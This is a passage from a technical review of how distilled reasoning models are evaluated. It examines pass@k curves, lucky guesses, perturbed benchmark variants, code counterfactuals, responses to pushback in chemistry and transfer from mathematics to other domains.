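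DeepSeek's student may simply have learned more of everything. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) quote a score of 83.9% for it on MATH-500 in *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning*. The reasoning-only student started from the same base model and reached 68%, so its accuracy improved roughly a third as much, though the test settings differed. A comparison that isolated the effect of knowledge would use one teacher and equal numbers of traces of similar length. One student would train on problems the base model sometimes solves, and the other on problems it never solves.

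Another experiment by Kim and colleagues gives clearer evidence that distillation can raise accuracy without giving the student new capability. They used an RLVR-trained model as the teacher and fine-tuned its base model on the teacher's correct answers to the MATH training questions. This raised the base model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 62.6% to 74.2%. The teacher's pass@256 was 97.0%, slightly below the base model's original 97.2%, so the teacher did not solve a wider range of problems. Training the base model on its own correct answers raised accuracy by only 0.8 points, so the teacher's answers were evidently better to learn from.

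Training on a small set of traces can also shift the early part of a pass@k curve a long way. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained the Qwen2.5-32B base model on R1's responses to 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, including the incorrect responses. They gave the base model the prompt style that worked best for it and estimated pass@8 from 40 answers per problem.

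| Test | Base model, one attempt (%) | Base model, pass@8 (%) | Student, one attempt (%) | Student, pass@8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.8 | 46.9 | 61.2 | 82.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3 | 27.9 | 50.0 | 74.7 |
| HMMT February 2025 | 1.9 | 10.0 | 34.6 | 65.0 |

On all three competitions, the student solved more problems with one attempt than the base model did with eight, although one of the student's AIME answers was longer than eight of the base model's combined. A large increase in pass@8 therefore does not require hundreds of thousands of training samples. But these old AIME problems probably included many that the base model could not solve, so the result is also compatible with Kim and colleagues' explanation.

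More importantly, eight attempts are too few to show that the base model would never catch up. Hu, Lu and colleagues also tested DAPO-32B, an RLVR-trained model with the same base. At eight attempts on AIME 2024, it led the base model by 71.3% to 46.9%. But when Yue and colleagues sampled many more answers from these two models on the same competition, the base model eventually overtook DAPO-32B. The distilled student's lead at eight attempts is larger and might last with more sampling.

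### How gains depend on difficulty

Training set size seems to matter more for some problems than others. In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) sorted the 30 problems of AIME 2024 into four tiers and trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on different numbers of R1 traces. The table gives each model's average accuracy in each tier over eight attempts per problem, and the share of all 30 problems it solved at least once. DeepSeek's student, included for comparison, started from Qwen2.5-32B without instruction tuning.

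| Model | Easy, 4 problems (%) | Medium, 10 (%) | Hard, 12 (%) | Extremely hard, 4 (%) | Solved at least once (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 71.9 | 13.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 33.3 |
| 200 traces | 78.1 | 58.8 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 53.3 |
| 2,000 traces | 100.0 | 92.5 | 38.5 | 0.0 | 83.0 |
| 20,000 traces | 96.9 | 93.8 | 49.0 | 0.0 | 80.0 |
| DeepSeek's 32B student | 100.0 | 92.5 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 83.3 |
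| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 78.1 | 9.4 | 90.0 |

As the number of traces increased from 2,000 to 20,000, accuracy on hard problems rose by about ten points, but the share of problems solved at least once did not increase. The additional traces seem to have made the student more reliable without widening the range of problems it could solve. These results are quite uncertain because the test is so short and Sun and colleagues trained most of these students only once.

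The sharp rise on medium problems came early, and the topic of the traces hardly affected it. Students trained on 1,000 long traces from a single topic, such as algebra, inequalities or geometry, averaged between 87.5% and 92.9% on the medium tier. A thousand solutions about inequalities are unlikely to teach the facts needed for geometry and counting problems, so the base model probably already knew most of the necessary mathematics and learned from the traces to work longer and check its results.

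New knowledge is probably not the only thing that raises pass@k, at least for small $k$. The base model failed all eight attempts on half of the medium problems, but it may still be able to solve some of them. A model with a 31% chance of success on each attempt would fail eight times in a row about 5% of the time. Running the base model a few hundred times on each problem would show how many it can't solve.

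The tiers are partly circular, because Sun and colleagues defined them by the scores of models like the ones they were testing. A problem was medium if a student trained on a small set of traces solved it more than half the time, so such students were bound to do fairly well on that tier. But the single-topic students were new models, and they did about as well as the models used to define the tier. Sun and colleagues also found similar tiers on AIME 2025.

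On the hard tier, they attribute failures to instability over many steps. If the model completes step $j$ with probability $s_j$, independently of the others, it completes all the steps with probability $\prod_j s_j$. They split one geometry problem into four sub-questions, which the student s1.1, trained on 1,000 traces, answered correctly 100%, 100%, 87.5% and 37.5% of the time. The product is 33%, close to the 37.5% it scored on the whole problem. Such a student can carry out every step but fails most of the time because of one weak step, so its pass@k will be high even though its accuracy is low.

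Sun and colleagues go further and suggest that small-scale students could solve as many AIME problems as R1. Their best students, trained on geometry traces, solved 90% of the problems at least once, the same as R1. But the students' figure pools 32 attempts from four separately trained students, while R1 had eight attempts. R1 also solved some of the extremely hard problems, on which nearly all of the students scored zero. With equal numbers of attempts, R1 would probably have solved more problems than the students.

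### Gains after several stages of training

Many developers follow distillation with other training, which makes a higher curve harder to attribute to distillation. Xu, Peng and colleagues at Microsoft trained Phi-4-Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, in four stages. They fine-tuned it on a very large set of correct R1 traces, then on a smaller, harder selection. Next they used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train it to prefer correct answers over incorrect ones, and they finished with RLVR. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 10.0% to 43.3% after the two rounds of distillation, to 50.0% after DPO and to 57.5% after RLVR.

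Xu, Peng and colleagues report that pass@k on AIME 2024 rose substantially, and they credit distillation with extending what the model can do. But they measured that curve after DPO, so it combines the effects of both methods. Distillation accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, so it is the likelier cause, but confirming this would require a curve for the model before DPO. RLVR then raised the curve by about another 7 points on average, whereas Yue and colleagues would have expected it to narrow the range of problems solved. RLVR may be more productive on a distilled student because the student already tries a wider variety of approaches.

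Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, changed a model's pass@k curve without a stronger teacher. They started with AIME problems that the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B had failed in all 32 attempts, and had human solutions to 417 of them. Training the model directly on these solutions lowered its pass@k on newer and harder competitions. They suggest that experts leave out steps that a human reader can fill in but the model cannot.

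Mendes and colleagues then gave a frozen copy of the model each human solution and had it write a detailed version in its own style. The copy sometimes skipped to a result it had been given instead of deriving it. To keep these jumps from being learned, they trained the student to match the copy that had the full solution and to differ from another copy that had only the intermediate results. The student beat the base model on all the mathematics benchmarks, and its lead widened as $k$ increased. Across this experiment and similar ones with Qwen3 models, they report improvements of up to 31% in pass@128.

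The base model had failed every training problem in this experiment, so the result fits Kim and colleagues' claim that a student needs material beyond its base model's reach. But training directly on the human solutions made the model worse, even though they contained the same mathematics as the rewritten ones. Evidently the model also needed the new knowledge in a form it could learn from. Ordinary fine-tuning on traces produced higher scores on the training problems but lower scores on the new competitions, so researchers who measured pass@k only on the training problems would have chosen the wrong method.

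### Lucky guesses

A program that marks only final answers can't tell a solution from a guess, and many attempts mean many guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The chance that 256 uniform random guesses include the right one is

$$1 - \left(\frac{999}{1000}\right)^{256} = 22.6\%.$$

Over 30 problems, pure guessing would produce nearly seven apparent solutions. Real models don't guess uniformly, and one that has narrowed the answer to 20 plausible values and varies its choice will almost certainly hit the right one. Guessing therefore tends to help whichever model varies its answers more, often the base model, because repeating the same wrong answer never solves the problem. This can make the two models' curves meet even when the student is ahead.

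The problem is far worse on multiple-choice tests, because a random guesser with four options would score practically 100% at 128 attempts. Mendes and colleagues report pass@128 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Their Qwen2.5 model scored 85.9% before training and 84.3% afterwards. Both scores are below what random guessing would achieve, so they mainly reflect how much the model varies its answers and are weak evidence of how well it can answer science questions.

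Yue and colleagues checked for guessing in mathematics by reading the models' reasoning traces. They first removed AIME 2024 problems that a base model sometimes got right when it had to answer without any working, which left 18. Of these, they examined the problems that a model solved on fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had seven such problems, and five of the six clear cases had at least one valid trace. For the RLVR-trained model, four of six had one. On GSM8K, 24 of the base model's 25 rarely solved problems had a valid trace. Most rare successes were therefore not guesses, at least for those two models. Yue and colleagues did not report the same check for DeepSeek's student.

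Deciding whether a trace is valid can be hard. One base-model trace that Yue and colleagues publish as correct concerns a town of 900 residents and the number who own all four of certain items. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel in the subtraction, so the final answer, 73, is correct. Because the method is sound, one reader might accept the trace as evidence that the model can solve the problem, while another might reject it for its arithmetic.

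Lucky guesses are mostly not a problem in programming tasks, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance. Yue and colleagues found that the pass@k curves of RLVR-trained models and their starting models cross on these tasks too, so guessing can't fully explain the crossing.

### Temperature and unsolved problems

Raising the sampling temperature makes answers more varied, which can raise pass@k at large $k$ while lowering accuracy. A student that looks narrower than its base model may therefore only need a higher temperature. Yue and colleagues tested this on an RLVR-trained model by raising its temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Temperatures above 1.0 made the base model incoherent and lowered its score.

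Kim and colleagues used different settings for their two students. They sampled DeepSeek's student at a temperature of 0.6, as its developers advise, and the base model at 0.9. The lower temperature should have put DeepSeek's student at a disadvantage when $k$ was large, yet that student still led. But 0.9 may have been too high for a small raw model, and a temperature nearer 0.6 might have raised the base model's curve. A fairer test would try several temperatures for each model on separate problems and choose the best one for each value of $k$. Mendes and colleagues ran their base model at four temperatures, from 0.6 to 1.2, for this reason.

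Even 256 failures do not prove that a problem is beyond a model. If a model fails $n$ times in a row, its true success rate could, with 95% confidence, be anything up to

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n},$$

which is 1.2% for 256 attempts. Kim and colleagues use this as their working definition of a problem outside a model's reach. Pooling several problems allows a stronger conclusion. Their base model left 13 AIME 2025 problems unsolved after 256 attempts each and solved none of them when they extended the test to 512. That amounts to 3,328 more failures, so its average success rate on those 13 problems was probably below 0.1%. DeepSeek's student must have solved at least four of the 13. A buyer who would never sample thousands of answers can reasonably treat those as problems the base model could not solve.

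### Requiring more than one correct answer

Evaluators can make pass@k stricter by counting a sample as correct only if its answer is right and its trace is valid. In the estimator, $c_i$ becomes the number of such samples. This deals with guesses directly, but reading hundreds of traces per problem takes a long time. A judge model can check the traces instead, but its errors affect the results, and one wrongly accepted trace among 256 is enough to count a problem as solved.

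It takes less work to require several correct answers. With 256 uniform guesses at an AIME answer, the chance of being right at least once is 22.6%, but it falls to 2.8% for at least twice and 0.2% for at least three times. Requiring three correct answers would therefore remove almost all successes from pure guessing, and would make the right-hand end of the curve less sensitive to a single lucky answer.

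A minimum success rate works the same way, but a high one defeats the purpose of sampling many answers. If the minimum is 5%, a problem that the base model solves on 1% of attempts counts as unsolved. A student that solves it half the time then appears to have gained a new capability, when training may only have made a rare success common. An evaluator should therefore set the minimum just high enough to exclude guessing, and report the curve with and without it.

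## Perturbed and symbolic variants of test problems

Sampling many answers shows how often a model solves a benchmark's original problems, but not whether it could solve slightly different versions of them. A student may remember an answer, or may have learned a routine that works only for problems worded in a familiar way. To test for this, researchers create perturbed variants by changing a problem's numbers, wording or structure, then check whether the student still outperforms its base model.

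### How researchers make variants

A program can generate many variants from one template. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made templates from 100 problems in the school mathematics test GSM8K. They replaced names and numbers with variables, gave each variable a range, and added conditions to keep the problems sensible, such as requiring a quantity to divide evenly. They then drew 50 versions of each template to make 50 tests of 100 problems each.

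Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 then-current models, none of them distilled reasoning students. Changing only the names had little effect on average scores, while changing the numbers lowered them more. For 21 models, the score on the original problems was above the middle of the scores on the variants. The researchers suggest that some originals had leaked into the training data. But all 25 models answered the same 100 originals, so if those happened to be slightly easier than the variants, most models would show the same pattern.

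GSM-Symbolic treats differences in a model's scores across its 50 test sets as a sign of fragile reasoning. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's were about 15 points apart. Chance could explain these gaps. If a model gets 80% of problems right, its score on a set of 100 problems has a standard error of 4 points, and the highest of 50 such scores would typically exceed the lowest by about 18 points.

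Some of the researchers' edits make a problem longer. In one original problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. One variant lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, for a total of $24. Another also takes 25% off bills over $10, which reduces the total to $18. Scores fell as the researchers added clauses, but each added clause also gives a model another chance to make a mistake.

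Other edits add a detail that should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

The original method still works for all of these variants except the longer ones. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also tests problems that require a different method. Twelve PhD students wrote two variants of each of 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH collection, a "simple" one that the original method solves and a "hard" one that it does not. They changed as little text as possible while making sure that the answer changed.

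The table shows one of their originals and its hard variant. The middle row is an invented example of a simple edit.

| Form | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Ten people sit around a round table, and three are chosen at random. What is the probability that they sit in consecutive seats? | 1/12 |
| Same method | The same question with eight people. | 1/7 |
| Different method | Ten people, but the three are chosen in order. What is the probability that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third? | 1/36 |

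In the original problem, 10 of the 120 possible groups of three sit together. With eight people instead of ten, 8 of 56 do. In the variant where order matters, the second person chosen must be the one in the middle. Each of the 10 groups can be chosen in two such orders, and there are 720 ordered choices in total, so the probability is 20/720. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this ordered variant wrong in half of 20 attempts, and about 30% of its errors came from treating it as the original problem.

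The two kinds of edit can expose different weaknesses. Nwadike and colleagues define memorisation as recall that survives only small changes in wording, comprehension as learned associations that survive paraphrases and minor changes, and reasoning as a search whose steps depend on the problem. By these definitions, a student that can still solve a problem after its numbers change has done more than memorise, but it may still be following a familiar pattern that fails on a hard variant.

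MetaMath-13B, an older mathematics model among the 18 that Huang and colleagues tested, shows what memorisation can look like. It scored 32.3% on original problems from MATH's training set but only 5.2% on originals from the test set. This advantage disappeared on the simple variants, which changed the numbers. The model scored 7.3% on variants of the training problems and 7.8% on variants of the test problems.

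All 18 models scored lower on the hard variants than on the originals, by 5 to 32 points. Huang and colleagues examined 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed about 40% to memorised methods applied where they didn't fit. But the hard variants also require more mathematics, so part of the drop would occur in any model.

### The gain on variants

A student's lower score on variants proves little on its own, though it is often taken as a sign of brittle reasoning or leaked test problems, as Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) point out in *Test of Time*. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that renaming the variables in advanced problems barely affected most models, while a deeper rewrite lowered the score of OpenAI's o3 from 51.5% to 38.6% and that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 78.4% to 63.5%. If models this strong lose 13 to 15 points, a similar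 loss in a student is not evidence about distillation in particular.

The base model provides the missing comparison. If $S$ is the student's score and $B$ the base model's, the gains from distillation on the original problems and on the variants are

$$G_{\text{orig}} = S_{\text{orig}} - B_{\text{orig}}, \qquad G_{\text{var}} = S_{\text{var}} - B_{\text{var}}.$$

Suppose the base model scores 50 on the original problems and 45 on the variants, while the student scores 80 and 60. The gain from distillation is 30 points on the originals and 15 on the variants. The student's score drops by 20 points and the base model's by 5, so 15 of the points that distillation added appear only on the original problems. If the base model had scored 30 on the variants, the gain would be 30 points on both sets, and the variants' greater difficulty could explain the student's whole drop.

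As with any new problems, a gain that survives counts against memorised answers but doesn't rule out better formatting or elicitation.

The comparison uses four scores, and each has its own sampling error. With 100 originals and one variant of each, the standard error of the change in the gain is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.45 \times 0.55 + 0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} \approx 0.095,$$

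or 9.5 points, if the errors are independent. The 15-point loss in the example could then be luck. With 279 problems, as in *MATH-Perturb*, the standard error is about 6 points. Drawing many variants from each template reduces the error in the variant scores, but the originals remain a small, fixed set.

*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) pairs 677 GSM8K problems with variants that change only names or number formats, such as "60 percent" for "60%", and counts a "flip" when a model answers the original correctly and the variant incorrectly. An evaluator comparing a student with its base this way should also count flips from wrong to right. If a model has an independent 80% chance of solving each version, it will flip from right to wrong on 16% of pairs and from wrong to right on another 16%, with no change in accuracy.

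### Flawed variants, ceilings and floors

Editing a problem can introduce errors. New numbers may produce an impossible quantity, such as half a person, or the editor may work out the new answer incorrectly. Suppose that 10% of the variants have wrong answers in the answer key and that no model matches them. Every score then falls by a tenth. The base model in the example would drop from 50 to 45, as it did, and the student from 80 to 72. The gain would shrink from 30 points to 27 without any weakness in the student. Wrong answers in the key would not be enough to explain a fall to 60.

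Researchers therefore check their variants in several ways. Mirzadeh and colleagues reviewed ten samples from each template by hand and rechecked any question that fewer than two models answered correctly. Huang and colleagues had a second annotator check every answer, then reviewed every case where o1-mini disagreed with the answer key. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) starts from the same 100 problems as *GSM-Symbolic*, applies seven families of edits at five levels of strength, and keeps only the variants that pass a validity check.

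Easy tests can also hide differences between models. In *MATH-Perturb*, o1-mini scored 94.3% on the originals and 95.0% on the simple variants, which leaves almost no room for a better model to score higher. If a base model scores 90% on the originals and its student scores 98%, the gain is only 8 points. On harder variants they might score 75% and 95%, and the gain would appear to be 20 points, even though the student has learned nothing that applies only to the variants.

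Very hard variants can shrink a gain artificially. Suppose a base model's score falls from 10% on the original problems to 1% on the variants, while its student's score falls from 40% to 6%. The gain drops from 30 points to 5, but the student's odds of success (correct answers per wrong answer) are about six times the base model's on both sets. Evaluators can avoid much of this distortion by choosing problems on which neither model scores close to 0% or 100%, and by reporting all four scores so that readers can see where the gain came from.

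### Students trained on one kind of program

Few studies of variants report scores for both a distilled student and its base model. *OpenThoughts* (2025), which describes the training of the student OpenThinker3-7B, tests distilled models on short word puzzles called Alice in Wonderland problems. Their scores varied widely between versions of a puzzle with the same solution structure, which the paper interprets as a failure to generalise. On average, the distilled models still did much better than models without reasoning training. The fluctuations are evidence that the students are unreliable, but they don't show how much of the gain from distillation remains on the variants, because each student's base wasn't tested on the same versions.

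Huang and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning on a narrow range of problems would hurt models on hard variants. Their evidence was indirect and came from putting an original problem and its solution in the prompt. Nearly all models then did better on simple variants. On hard variants, the example helped with some problems and misled the models on others, so most models improved by less than 5 points.

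*Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai et al., 2025) tested fine-tuning directly and included the base models. Each question gives the model a short Python function with a hidden input, along with what the function returned for one visible input. The model has to work out what the function would have returned for another visible input.

In one of their functions, the hidden value $r$ is a whole number from 2 to 8. If the visible input $x$ is greater than 15, the function returns $x + r$ when $r$ is below 5 and $r \times x$ otherwise. If $x$ is 15 or less, it returns $r - x$. Suppose it returned 19 for $x = 16$. Then $r$ must be 3, so the function would have returned −7 for $x = 10$. A model can't solve the problem without inferring $r$.

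Vashishtha and colleagues wrote 5,500 training questions about functions with simple if-else conditions. The teacher, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model, attempted each question up to eight times, stopping when it reached the correct answer. They then fine-tuned three instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on the teacher's traces, and separately trained the same models with RLVR on the same kind of question.

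They tested the students on new functions of the trained kind and on three sorts of variant: longer if-else functions, functions with three hidden values and simple "for" loops, and functions with "while" loops. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over three answers per question:

| Test functions | Base model (%) | Distilled student (%) | Gain from distillation (points) | Gain from RLVR (points) |
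|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 13.9 | 59.0 | 45.1 | 53.9 |
| Longer if-else functions | 28.2 | 41.7 | 13.5 | 30.1 |
| Three hidden values | 17.9 | 23.3 | 5.4 | 18.4 |
| While loops | 3.3 | 2.1 | −1.2 | 4.8 |

Vashishtha and colleagues conclude that distilled students can handle changes to surface features, such as length, but not a new causal structure or new control logic. The scores support the claim about structure and logic better than the claim about surface features. On longer functions, the student kept less than a third of its original gain over the base model. The student scored 17 points lower on these functions than on the trained kind, while the base model scored 14 points higher, so the gain shrank by almost 32 points. Comparing only the student's scores would miss nearly half of that loss.

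The smaller students kept somewhat more of their gain. At 1.5 billion parameters, the student gained 39.1 points on the kind of problem it was trained on, 19.2 on longer functions, 13.3 on problems with three hidden values and 1.6 on while loops. At 3 billion, the gains were 41.4, 18.0, 10.5 and −0.5, in the same order. None of the three students gained much on while loops, and the losses there are too small to show that distillation did harm.

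The scoring rule affects these figures. Some questions have several valid answers because more than one hidden value fits what the function returned, and the table's scores give credit only for the complete set. With partial credit for partly correct sets, the 7-billion-parameter student's gain on longer functions falls from 13.5 points to 6.5, so part of the gain probably came from completing sets that the base model had already got partly right.

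The teacher scored 63.1% on while loops, so a floor effect doesn't explain the students' failure on them. The students' traces suggest why they failed. A judge model, o4-mini, gave the distilled students lower marks for planning on the unfamiliar functions. They often stopped inferring the hidden value and either tried every possibility or assumed a value.

Distillation doesn't always produce such narrow gains. The teacher was itself a distilled student, and it beat the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model of the same size by 51.9 points on simple if-else functions, 48.0 on longer ones, 13.1 with three hidden values and 56.9 on while loops. This isn't an exact before-and-after comparison, because DeepSeek started from the base model, and its training data may have contained many loops. Still, the results show that a student trained on about 800,000 varied samples can handle programs that students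 trained on 5,500 questions of one kind could not.

Narrow questions aren't the whole explanation either, because RLVR also used if-else functions and its gains held up better on every kind of variant. Perhaps the students learned a routine from the teacher's traces that suited if-else functions, while reinforcement learning rewarded any method that worked. But the best RLVR score on while loops, from the 3-billion-parameter model, was only 10.5%, so training on if-else functions did not teach any of the models to handle loops well.

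Developers can also train on variants, in which case high scores on similar variants no longer show that a model generalises to unfamiliar changes. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) describes training models to check altered solutions rather than solve problems. Whether a student gained robustness from a teacher's explanations evidently depended on the student. Learning from them worked best for Phi-4-Reasoning, which located errors in altered solutions with 93.7% accuracy. For Qwen3-14B, it did worse than another fine-tuning recipe, which raised accuracy on the same task from 14.35% to 81.67%.

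### Pushback in chemistry

Some researchers keep the problem the same and change the conversation around it. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the main product of a chemical reaction. The models read and write molecules in SMILES, which represents a molecule as a line of text. Kimi K3, a much stronger open model, was given the recorded products for 40,000 reactions and wrote traces for them.

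Qwen3-8B predicted 1.2% of 5,000 test reactions correctly before distillation and 31.0% after. Format explains little of this gain. With worked examples in the prompt, the base model put its answer in the right place in up to 89% of the replies it finished, but its accuracy stayed at 1% to 2%, and more than half of its valid answers repeated the starting material.

The researchers then trained the student on its own correct answers, which raised accuracy to 38.9%, and used DPO to raise it to 42.8%. After each stage, they gave the student its previous answer and told it the answer was wrong, whether or not it was. As a control, they neutrally asked it to review its work.

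| Stage | Accuracy after neutral review (%) | Change when told it was wrong (points) | Correct answers abandoned when told they were wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 28.0 | −3.7 | 31.0 |
| Training on its own correct answers | 38.3 | −4.1 | 21.5 |
| DPO | 41.1 | −9.2 | 32.3 |

After a neutral review, the student abandoned only 3% to 6% of its correct answers. When told it was wrong, it corrected 6% of its incorrect ones. Even a hint of a problem lowered its score by 2.1 points after DPO, compared with 0.3 after distillation. Asking the student to think longer or consider alternatives before answering did not raise accuracy at any stage.

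The model's failure to find better answers is stronger evidence that it is weak at chemistry than its willingness to change its answers. Aneesh and colleagues argue that an ideal model would ignore the feedback, since it contains no information about the reaction. But the model couldn't know that the researchers sent the same message after right and wrong answers, and more than half of its first answers were wrong at every stage, so taking the message seriously was not unreasonable. It also had to reconsider without its earlier reasoning, which the chat template removes from the conversation.

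The study doesn't show that distillation made the model fragile. The researchers did not test the base model's response to feedback, and at 1.2% accuracy it had almost no correct answers to lose. The loss under feedback more than doubled between distillation and DPO, so the later training is a more likely cause of that increase. Even without pushback, when the researchers sampled a new answer after distillation, 41.8% of the student's correct predictions became incorrect, although enough incorrect ones became correct to keep overall accuracy about the same.

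Changing the reactions themselves would be a closer equivalent of *GSM-Symbolic*. A molecule can have several valid SMILES strings, so an evaluator could rewrite the inputs without changing the chemistry, then compare the student's gain on the original and rewritten versions.

Adding information that the test prompts omit could expose another superficial gain. For 450 of the 457 test reactions classed as reductions, the prompt lists no reagents, because the dataset leaves out the reducing agent. Kimi K3 scored 2.6% on reductions, mostly because it predicted that nothing would happen. Its 8-billion-parameter student scored 43.8% after all three stages. The student had learned from the training data that a reaction takes place even when the prompt names nothing to cause it. If Kimi K3 caught up once the prompt named the reducing agent, most of the student's lead would reflect familiarity with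 the dataset's omissions rather than better knowledge of reductions.

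## Tests in domains the traces did not cover

Researchers also train a student on traces from one domain, usually mathematics, and test it on others, such as programming, science or following instructions. This is a wider test than using variants of a maths problem or a chemical reaction, which stay within the subject of the training traces. Memorised maths answers don't help with a biology question, and neither does a routine that works for only one type of equation. If the student still beats its base model, it probably learned something more general.

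If a student trained on mathematics traces also improves in other domains, it may have learned a way of reasoning, such as checking results or abandoning an approach that has failed. It might also have learned a formatting habit, such as finishing with one clearly marked answer, which helps on biology questions too. Some domains also overlap with mathematics, since many physics questions need algebra.

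A low score outside mathematics is just as ambiguous. Suppose a student scores 40% on a programming test. If its base model also scores 40%, the student's gain in mathematics did not carry over to programming. If the base model scores 55%, training either damaged an ability or made it harder for the student to show it. If the base model scores 25%, the student has improved.

### Maths traces compared with maths rewards

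Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 published reasoning models. Models trained with reinforcement learning kept their abilities outside mathematics better than models fine-tuned on traces. But the published models also differed in size, base model and data, so the researchers then ran a controlled experiment.

Two copies of the Qwen3-14B base model were trained on the same set of about 47,000 maths problems. One was fine-tuned on traces by Qwen3-32B that reached the right answer, and the other was trained with RLVR. The table gives most of their results.

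| Test | Base model (%) | Distilled student (%) | RLVR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
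| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Huan and colleagues conclude that RLVR generalises well, while fine-tuning on traces often makes a model forget general abilities. In their survey, Yu and colleagues cite Huan and colleagues' paper as evidence that standard fine-tuning overfits severely.

Some of these losses look more like a problem with answer format than a loss of capability. HaluEval asks yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score about 50%. The student scored about 2%, more likely because the scorer could parse few of its answers than because it misjudged nearly every case. Format may also have inflated a gain. On ACPBench, which uses yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, the base model's 10.7% is worse than guessing, so part of the student's 58-point gain probably came from giving answers the scorer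 could parse.

The distilled student also used the format of its training traces on tasks where that format didn't help. The researchers asked the student and an RLVR model for a resignation email with its title in double angle brackets, then counted the tokens in each reply that the base model would have ranked differently. The student's reply had 158 such tokens, including many instances of "Wait" and "Alternatively", and the RLVR model's had 14.

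Huan and colleagues attribute the losses to drift, meaning that fine-tuning moves a model's internal representations further than RLVR does. Their measurements only partly support this. On the four non-reasoning tests (the last four in the table), the average shift was 38.2 for the distilled student and 36.9 for the RLVR model, but the student scored 21.1% on average and the RLVR model scored 53.2%. Such similar shifts can't explain so large a difference in scores.

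### A transfer score that depends on one test

To summarise transfer in one number, Huan and colleagues define a Transferability Index. If a trained model scores $S_i$ on test $i$ and its base model scores $B_i$, the relative gain on that test is $S_i/B_i - 1$. The index for a group of tests is the average relative gain in that group divided by the average for the maths tests:

$$\text{TI} = 100 \times \frac{\text{mean of } (S_i/B_i - 1) \text{ over the group}}{\text{mean of } (S_i/B_i - 1) \text{ over the maths tests}}.$$

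A positive index means scores in the group rose on average. On the non-reasoning tests, the index was −41.2 for the distilled student and +29.3 for the RLVR model.

Relative gains give the most weight to tests on which the base model scored badly. The student's base model scored below chance on ACPBench, and the student's rise there counts as a gain of 541%. The student gained 31% on GPQA-Diamond and lost 26% on LiveCodeBench and 7% on HeadQA. For these four tests of other reasoning, the published scores give an index of about 86 for the student and 84 for the RLVR model, although the paper lists 68.6 and 79.6. Without ACPBench, the indices would be about 0 and 15.

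Dividing by the gain in mathematics also distorts the index when that gain is small. The researchers trained another student on replies the teacher wrote with its long thinking mode off. This student averaged 29.0% on the non-reasoning tests, better than the main student's 21.1%, yet its index was −250 because its maths scores had risen so little that the division magnified its losses. Percentage-point gains for each test are easier to interpret.

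### Eight passes instead of one

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, used the same base model and teacher but got a very different result. They trained the student for one pass on 20,480 maths traces with correct answers. The student improved a lot in mathematics but only a little in science and programming, and it became worse at following instructions. Huan and colleagues found something similar.

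When the researchers continued training to eight passes, scores on several tests outside mathematics fell at first, then recovered and ended above the base model's. Replies grew much longer early in training, then shortened, and tended to be longest when scores were lowest. Early versions of the student often kept exploring unproductive paths. The student seems to have learned to write at the length of the traces before it learned to use that length well, so an evaluator who tested it early would mostly have measured trace form.

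Scores depended on repetition as well as the amount of training. With the number of updates and the batch size fixed, a student trained eight times on each of about 2,500 traces scored 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, while one trained once on all 20,480 scored 46.8%. Overtraining, with sixteen passes at a high, constant learning rate, lowered scores in both mathematics and other domains.

Training length probably explains much of the disagreement over science and programming, but not the collapse on HaluEval. The student that saw each of the 20,480 traces once scored 75.2% on HaluEval, compared with 2.3% for Huan and colleagues' student. The two teams also got different scores from the same untrained model. It scored 35.7% and 54.7% on HaluEval, and 60.4% and 77.8% on MATH500. Their prompts, token limits or scoring rules must have differed, and such differences could account for much of the apparent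 damage.

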